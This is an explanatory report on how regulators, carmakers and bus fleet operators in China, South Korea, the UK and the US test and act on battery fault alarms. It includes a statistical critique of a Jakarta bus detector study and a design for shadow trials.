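| Alarm at minute 1, pack on fire at minute 10, danger in the cabin at minute 12 | Pass | Fail |
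| Alarm at minute 10, no fire and no smoke in the cabin | Pass, as there is no danger to warn of | Fail |

The Chinese rule is much stricter about the pack, but it allows the alarm to come several minutes after the first cell has burnt out. Even cell voltage, the slowest signal to react in Koch and colleagues' tests, reacted much sooner than that, so a carmaker should be able to meet this requirement with a simple fixed limit and no machine learning.

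According to 京报网's *电动汽车两项“最严国标”7月落地，要求电池碰撞不起火不爆炸* (2026), a report from a Beijing news site, newly submitted models have had to comply since 1 July 2026, and models already on sale have until July 2027. The same dates apply to GB 18384-2025, the standard for the whole electric car. It requires the car to monitor its electrical insulation while driving or supplying power to other equipment, and to raise an alarm at once if the insulation is inadequate. It also requires a physical switch that disconnects the battery even if the car's screen has failed. The insulation alarm helps protect against electric shock, but it can miss a short circuit inside a cell, because the insulation between the pack and the car's body can remain intact.

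### Chinese alarm categories and inspections

China's remote-monitoring standard, GB/T 32960.3, has categories for less immediate faults. Its 2016 edition gives separate alarm flags to high battery temperature, large temperature differences and poor consistency among cells. It has three more for a state of charge that is too low, too high or jumping. The car also reports the level of its most serious fault. A level 1 fault doesn't affect normal driving, level 2 means the driver should limit the car's use, and level 3 means the driver should stop immediately. The 2025 edition adds a level 4.

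Most detectors try to improve on these three kinds of alarm, but the 2016 edition lets each carmaker decide which faults belong to which level. One carmaker could set its consistency alarm at a voltage spread of 50 millivolts and another at 200. A national count of these alarms therefore partly reflects the carmakers' settings, and a detector trained on the alarms may learn those settings too.

Regulators can also have batteries checked at periodic vehicle inspections. China's GB/T 44500-2024, in use since March 2025, adds a battery safety check, done during charging, to the inspection of electric cars. In 2024, South Korea announced similar plans to check cell voltages, battery temperature and charging status at regular inspections, according to Asia Economy's *Government Announces 'Electric Vehicle Fire Safety Management Measures'*.

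An inspection can find a cell that already differs greatly from its neighbours, including one whose alarm the owner has ignored. A single set of readings is much less likely to reveal a slow leak, especially if balancing has hidden it. If a short circuit begins a week after an inspection, the next inspection may come too late. Inspections would be more useful for judging detectors if inspectors also recorded which cars had raised alarms beforehand.

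### South Korea sends the alarm to the fire station

After a fire in August 2024 in the underground car park of an apartment complex in Incheon, the South Korean government announced a standard with three battery risk levels (caution, warning and danger). It also announced a trial in which a car at the danger level would alert the fire services automatically. The announcement gave no temperatures, voltages or other thresholds for the levels. The government estimated that 440,000 of the country's 600,000 electric cars already had the necessary battery monitoring, that 100,000 could receive it in an update and that 60,000 early models could not.

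The pilot began on 21 April 2025 with 40,000 cars, as Asia Economy's *Pilot Project* describes. They comprised 10,000 Hyundai IONIQ 5s, 10,000 Kia EV6s and 20,000 cars from BMW and MINI, all able to monitor the battery and communicate while parked. The alarm travels as follows:

1. The BMS detects signs of a fire while the car is driving, charging or parked.
2. The car notifies the manufacturer's customer service centre.
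3. The centre phones the local fire station and gives the car's model, number plate and location, along with the owner's contact details.
4. The owner receives a phone call and a text message.

Owners must agree in advance to share their personal and location data. The design covers parked cars, which the US warning rule leaves out, and it doesn't depend on the owner being awake. But it needs a working connection, which an underground car park like the one in Incheon may not have. The phone call also takes time, although a person at the service centre may spot an obvious error before the firefighters set out.

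The organisers expected some false alarms. The fire agency and the carmakers agreed to update their manuals using the pilot's data, including cases in which firefighters arrive and the battery doesn't burn. Someone then has to open the battery to tell whether the BMS was wrong or a cell failed without igniting the pack.

A pilot of this size can measure the burden of false alarms far sooner than the detection rate. At the Danish fire rate, 40,000 cars would have about four fires a year. In the Korean data on 156 fires, 54% began in the high-voltage battery, so the BMS would have about two fires a year to detect. To demonstrate a detection rate of 80%, it would have to detect 14 fires without a miss, which would take more than six years. By contrast, if the system wrongly flagged one healthy car in 1,000 each year, firefighters would have about 40 unnecessary call-outs in the first year, roughly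 18 for every battery fire.

By July 2025 the government was considering an expansion to 100,000 cars in 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Real-time Battery Abnormality Alerts for Electric Vehicles to Expand Next Year* (2025). With that many cars, the same 14 fires would take about two and a half years to occur. But pooling results across manufacturers assumes that their alarms are comparable. At the forum where an official discussed the expansion, Lee Kwangbeom, an adviser at a law firm, pointed out that each manufacturer sets its alerts for parked cars differently and called for general standards. Each manufacturer's results should therefore be published separately, including fires that occurred without an alarm.

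South Korea also uses incentives. Its new-car assessment programme scores the BMS on constant monitoring, automatic reporting and data storage. A carmaker can receive a lower fine for certain violations if it has developed and installed better battery monitoring. These incentives can spread the technology quickly, but a carmaker could earn points for a function that works in a demonstration and still misses many faults on the road.

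### What approval proves about a detector for latent faults

Approval can show that a car recognises a cell in thermal runaway and warns its occupants in time. In China, it also shows that the tested pack contained the failure. According to Liu Guibin, a standards official quoted in China Automotive News, the Chinese test examines how well the battery system protects people once a single cell is in thermal runaway. A latent-fault detector is supposed to raise its alarm days before that point, so the test does not assess it, and a car can pass with a detector that doesn't work or with none at all.

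One successful test is weak statistical evidence, even for the runaway alarm. By the formula used earlier for independent faults, one detection out of one gives a 95% lower bound of 5% on the detection rate. Engineers have other reasons to trust the alarm, such as knowing how heat and gas spread through the pack. They have much less knowledge of this kind about a neural network that looks for a deviation of a few millivolts. The tests also include no fleet of healthy cars, so they don't measure how often the alarm would go off without a fault.

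Regulators test the BMS when they can create the fault themselves. In the Chinese overcharge test, the technician disables the charger's own limit and keeps charging to see whether the battery system stops the current. FMVSS 305a has tests for overcharging, excessive discharge, overheating and external short circuits. NHTSA acknowledges that these tests don't address a short circuit inside a cell, which is one reason it asks for the extra documents.

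A similar test for slow leaks seems possible. A technician could connect a 100-ohm resistor across one cell in a complete car with an NCM battery and check whether the detector flags it within seven days. Unlike NHTSA's heater, the resistor would not destroy the battery, and every laboratory could use the same resistance. The test would be unfair to some cars with LFP batteries, whose voltage hardly changes as they discharge, and a resistor can't reproduce every real defect. But it would identify detectors that miss a steady leak of known size.

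Data on false alarms and missed faults would still have to come from cars in service. Regulators could require carmakers to report, for each software version, the alarms, the inspection findings and the failures that occurred without an alarm. The US documents are a weak substitute for such reports, because carmakers have to keep them for only five years after manufacture, and many cells will develop faults later.

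The UN may address latent faults in ageing cars in its next round of work on GTR 20, for which GlobalAutoRegs lists in-use battery safety as a topic. In March 2026 the European Commission asked for an initial four years for that round, so a UN requirement to detect such faults is unlikely before 2030.

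## What evidence do fleet operators need before acting on an alarm?

Depot staff have to respond to a battery alarm whether or not a regulator has tested the detector. The evidence they need depends on the response. Moving a bus outdoors requires little evidence, because a false alarm wastes only a little time and space. Staff need stronger evidence before they leave a fully charged bus indoors because no alarm has come, since doing so can put the whole depot at risk.

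### The choices after an alarm

The last column of this table is a workable division of authority, not a documented rule.

| Response | Main cost if the alarm is false | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and watch the readings | Almost none | Maintenance engineer |
| Stop charging or cap the charge | Less range, perhaps a missed trip | Depot supervisor |
| Take the vehicle out of service | A spare bus or cancelled trips; for a taxi driver, the day's fares | Driver in an emergency, otherwise the control room |
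| Park it outdoors, away from other vehicles | Yard space and someone to move it | Depot supervisor, at any hour |
| Inspect the battery | Technicians' time and days off the road | Maintenance manager, with the manufacturer |
| Withdraw every bus of that model | Routes without buses | Senior management or the transport authority |

London's transport authority suspended all 57 electric buses of one model after one of them burned while parked on 22 January, 11 days after a similar fire at another depot (Putney.news, *No clear cause of electric bus fire at Putney depot*, 2025). Engineers checked module voltages, took thermal images and ran software diagnostics before the buses gradually returned to service. But investigators never found a definite cause, so nobody could be sure that these checks would reveal the defect.

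Parking a bus outdoors after a battery alarm takes a lot of space. The American Public Transportation Association's *Out-of-Service Storage of Vehicles* (2026) recommends keeping a bus with a battery warning 50 feet (15 metres) from other vehicles and buildings if feasible, and at least 20 feet (6 metres) otherwise. A 40-foot bus needs about 1,400 square metres with 50 feet clear on every side, or about 360 square metres with 20 feet. Many city depots could quarantine only one or two buses at a time, which limits how many false alarms they can tolerate.

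Moving a bus away from its neighbours after an alarm can be worthwhile even if the detector is fairly poor. A week out of service is about 1/600 of a bus's 12-year design life. If moving the bus before a fire saves one neighbouring bus that is halfway through its life, the policy breaks even when one alarm in 300 comes before a fire. This crude estimate leaves out the costs of labour and cancelled trips, which weaken the case for moving the bus, and the injuries and depot damage avoided, which strengthen it.

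### What operators and insurers have put in writing

Few public documents specify how well battery monitoring in fleets must work, and most of those are advice. The closest to a requirement is the American Public Transportation Association's template contract for buying buses, whose clauses bind the bus builder once a transit agency includes them in a signed contract. The template requires the battery management system to monitor cell voltages and temperatures, report where a faulty battery is, trigger safety interlocks when it detects an unsafe condition, and send all its data to the bus's information system. But the battery manufacturer defines what counts as a fault, and the battery clauses set no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate, so a bus that monitors its battery using only fixed limits could comply.

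Authorities can ask suppliers for more data on alarms. Transport for London's *Bus Safety Standard 2* (2026) requires new buses to have systems that detect driver fatigue from 2027. Details of each alert should reach the operator's control team in near real time, and suppliers must give operators and the authority data on alerts across the fleet. These data-sharing terms would also suit battery alarms.

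Insurers' published guidance is advisory, and neither document cited here makes its recommendations a condition of cover. In *EV Transit Fleet Concerns* (2024), CIRSA, a risk pool for public bodies in Colorado, suggests connecting battery heat detectors to the building's fire alarm and writing down who does what in an emergency. In *Recognising and managing battery electric bus risks* (2022), the insurance broker WTW recommends thermal imaging in depots and recovery plans agreed with insurers and the emergency services.

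In a fire-safety guide, the bus maker Proterra (2023) tells drivers who get a critical battery warning to park outdoors, at least 20 feet from other objects, and let everyone off. The bus automatically blocks charging and limits its power. Nobody may work on it until Proterra's staff have assessed the situation and agreed on a plan with the owner.

The American Public Transportation Association also suggests two checks for stored buses, the second of which is much better at finding a gradual loss of charge. The first is a thermal-camera scan of a suspect battery at least once a day, with hourly rechecks if it is more than 5 °F (about 3 °C) warmer than its surroundings. This scan would miss a 100-ohm internal short circuit, which warmed a cell's surface by about half a degree in the earlier example. The second check sends a bus to quarantine if a pack loses more than 2% to 3% of its charge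 in a month. The same short circuit would drain a 150 ampere-hour cell by about 18% a month, which would exceed that limit if the pack's displayed charge followed its weakest cell, but not if it were an average over 100 cells.

### The Jakarta bus study

In *Early Warning Safety System Development for Electric Vehicle Batteries to Prevent Fires*, Happyanto, Anita and Hendriawan (2025) make the most ambitious published claim for a fleet detector. They fitted 50 electric buses in Jakarta's TransJakarta network with extra temperature, voltage, current and gas sensors, and collected data throughout 2024. A small computer on each bus combined two classifiers: a random forest (which takes the majority result from many decision trees) and a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between normal and dangerous readings).

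One study reports an accuracy of 94.7%, an average warning time of 8.3 minutes and 23 prevented "potential battery failures". It measured warning time up to the point when the battery reached a critical threshold, which may come well before or after thermal runaway. Eight minutes would usually be enough to stop a bus and get the passengers off, but not to arrange an inspection.

Happyanto and colleagues don't explain how they established that a failure had been prevented. They say they worked with the maintenance team and independently verified battery conditions, but they don't list the 23 cases, describe what technicians found or say what counted as a potential failure. A convincing account would give the alarm, the action and the confirmed defect for each bus.

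Twenty-three serious failures in 50 buses is also implausible. At the fault rates that Zhang and colleagues estimated for Chinese electric vehicles, 50 vehicles would have 0.02 to 0.04 faults a year. Buses are used more heavily than cars, so a better comparison may be NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V631* (2025), which covers 655 New Flyer buses whose cells can short-circuit near full charge. New Flyer learned of eight fires or smoke incidents in about two years. If all eight involved the recalled buses and every bus was in service throughout, the rate was 0.6% a year, or 0.3 incidents a year in a fleet of 50. The Jakarta figure is about 75 times as high, even though the New Flyer buses were recalled for dangerous batteries.

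The figure of 23 cases would be believable if it included loose connections, warm modules and unbalanced cells. These faults are worth fixing, but most would never have caused a fire. The study's cost–benefit ratio of 1:7.4 counts prevented losses, so it is only as reliable as the 23 cases.

The timing of the alarms is also odd. The researchers split the data by date and trained the classifiers on 80% of it. If that was the first 80% of the year, the finished model could have raised live alarms only in about the last ten weeks. An earlier version may have run before then, but the paper doesn't describe one.

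The test scores are also inconsistent. The study states a false alarm rate of 2.1%, but it also reports that the system passed 96.4% of healthy cases, which means 3.6% false alarms. If the rate was 3.6%, the reported precision implies that about 43% of the test cases were failures, while the accuracy implies about 65%. Nearly every reading in ordinary service is healthy, so precision at a depot would be lower than the reported 95.2%. It is also unclear what the 2.1% is a percentage of. If it is the percentage of bus-days with a false alarm, a fleet of 50 buses would have about 380 false alarms a year.

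Two of the study's design choices would also leave dangerous gaps in monitoring. It monitored buses only from 05:00 to 23:00, so it would have missed a fire like the one at Putney, and WTW considers depot charging the greatest risk. Each bus had only four voltage sensors. CIRSA notes that many electric buses run at 700 to 800 volts, which takes around 200 cells in series, so four sensors can't track each cell.

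The study shows that extra sensors and a small computer can work on buses in daily service, with a reported uptime of 99.4%, but it is weak evidence that the system prevents fires.

### How to run a shadow trial

An operator can test a detector on its own buses before relying on it. A trial for a depot of 100 buses could go like this:

1. **Set the limits.** The operator writes down what counts as a fault, a false alarm and a miss, and which results would end the trial.
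2. **Freeze the detector.** The supplier fixes the model, threshold and alarm rules, and the server records the software version on each bus every day. Smart Cities Dive describes why this matters: after a Proterra bus smoked in Miami in 2024, investigators found that something had overwritten an earlier software fix.
3. **Log every alarm.** The log includes the time of the reading, the time the alarm reached the server, and any gaps in the data. Depot staff don't see the alarms and keep responding to the bus's existing warnings.
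4. **Inspect flagged and unflagged buses.** Technicians measure capacity and self-discharge without knowing which buses raised alarms.
5. **Count the misses.** For at least a year, the operator checks every battery failure, replaced pack and fire against the log, including those on buses that were offline.
6. **Decide what the detector may do.** Passing might allow it to send buses outdoors, for example, but not to end an existing charging limit. If the supplier changes the model, the trial starts again.

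Hiding the alarms during a trial matters because responding to them changes what the trial can measure. In fatigue trials on around 400 buses, Transport for London found far fewer fatigue events in fleets whose drivers received alerts than in fleets that ran the system in shadow mode. Replacing a suspect pack would distort a battery trial in the same way.

A bus with a serious alarm should not stay in a full garage just to keep an experiment clean. An engineer outside the depot should see the alarms and have the authority to order the bus moved outdoors. This protects the other buses and still leaves the battery pack intact for inspection.

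Inspecting unflagged buses shows how often technicians find something wrong regardless of an alarm. If they find a slight imbalance in 6 of 20 flagged buses and 6 of 20 unflagged ones, the alarms did no better than random selection at finding imbalances. Without that comparison, the operator might count the six imbalances in flagged buses as successful detections.

The limits could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

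| Measure | Limit | Can one depot test it in a year? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Fewer than 5 per 100 buses a year | Yes |
| Delivery | 95% of alarms reach the person on duty within 5 minutes, day or night | Yes, by sending test alarms |
| Missing data | Someone follows up every bus that is silent for 24 hours | Yes |
| Detection rate | At least 80% of faults | No |

To be 95% confident of meeting the first limit, the depot could have at most one false alarm during the year.

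### Why one depot can't measure the detection rate

To demonstrate a detection rate of 80%, a system must detect at least 14 independent faults without missing any. The table shows how long fleets of different sizes would take to collect that many faults, at a typical fault rate of 0.05% a year and at the 0.6% rate of the recalled New Flyer buses.

| Fleet | Time at 0.05% a year | Time at 0.6% a year |
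|---|---|---|
| One depot, 100 buses | 280 years | 23 years |
| Large operator, 1,000 buses | 28 years | 2.3 years |
| Pooled data, 10,000 buses | 2.8 years | 3 months |

A depot can learn almost nothing about its detector's detection rate from a year without missed faults, because at the lower fault rate there is a 95% chance that no faults occur in that year.

Manufacturers can pool data from buses with the same battery, and they know which production batch each cell came from. New Flyer heard of one incident in August 2023, a second in June 2024 and six more by July 2025. An operator with one of those buses might have treated its fire as an isolated event. But even the manufacturer had only eight cases, and if a detector had caught all eight, the 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity would be 69%.

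If several operators pooled their data, they could compare manufacturers, and the data would include failures that a supplier might prefer to dispute. They would need common definitions of an alarm and a fault, which the Korean fire-alert pilot lacks. They would also have to report every bus they monitor, because they couldn't calculate a false alarm rate from interesting cases alone.

### Raw data and lost connections

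An operator that receives only a red or green light can't check a supplier's claims. It needs time-stamped cell voltages, temperatures and currents, along with the balancing record, fault codes and software versions. The template contract's requirement for "all data" is a good start, but a buyer should also specify how often the bus records each reading, who may keep the data and in what format.

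These rights matter most when a supplier goes out of business. Proterra filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and Phoenix Motorcars took over its bus business and the liability for a recall over liquid in battery packs. When NHTSA asked about the defect and the monitoring software meant to address it, Phoenix Motorcars replied that it hadn't designed or made the packs and lacked the expertise to assess them. New Flyer's customers face a similar problem because the battery supplier, XALT, is ceasing operations, according to New Flyer's parent company, NFI. New Flyer plans to fit another manufacturer's batteries, but they weren't yet available when it wrote to owners. A contract for a bus with a 12-year service life should require the supplier to hand over its alarm rules, data formats and test records if it stops supporting the detector.

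Proterra warns owners not to switch off the low-voltage supply after a critical alarm, because it powers both the coolant pumps and the remote data link. If someone switches it off, or the low-voltage battery runs flat in storage, the server stops receiving data when the bus most needs monitoring. The depot should then send someone to look at the bus, and park it outdoors if they can't restore the connection.

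### Alarms at night

On New Flyer's recalled buses, the driver's display shows temperature warnings only when the bus is on. The interim software caps the charge at 75% and monitors the battery for up to two hours after charging. If it detects a problem, it turns on the hazard lights and sounds buzzers. At an unstaffed depot there may be nobody to hear the buzzers, which is a good reason to follow CIRSA's advice to connect battery alarms to the building's fire alarm.

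Help from the manufacturer may also be delayed. In its guide, Proterra promises a reply within two hours on weekdays between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern Time, and otherwise by 9 a.m. on the next business day. An operator who called just after 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours. The night supervisor therefore needs the authority to move a bus or stop its charging without asking the manufacturer, and enough trained staff to do it.

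### Who is responsible for an ignored alarm?

A fire in Philadelphia in June 2025 showed that responsibility for retired electric buses can be unclear. It began in the battery of a mothballed Proterra bus, according to fire officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and destroyed about 16 buses at a yard of the transit agency SEPTA. In a letter to SEPTA, the Federal Transit Administration (2025) asked who holds "proactive accountability" for such buses after retirement.

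The remedy for the liquid in Proterra's packs was software that warns the driver, blocks charging and limits the bus's speed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) shows that only 109 of the 300 recalled buses had the software at the last count before the fire. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V887* (2025) lists 164 by the end of October 2025. Even with the software, a dashboard warning is little use in a stored bus that nobody starts.

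Proterra's guide tells owners never to ignore a fault light, and makes them bear the whole risk of relying on the guide. These terms may protect the manufacturer, but they don't establish who at a depot should act. The operator should name one person on each shift who must acknowledge every alarm, and a second who receives it if the first doesn't respond within a few minutes. Anyone who decides to keep a flagged bus in service should record the reason and the evidence.

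Staff may stop responding if most alarms are false. Transport for London says buses still hit low bridges despite a warning system, partly because false warnings undermine drivers' confidence. If a depot's staff regularly override an alarm, managers should find out whether the detector or the response is at fault before disciplining anyone.
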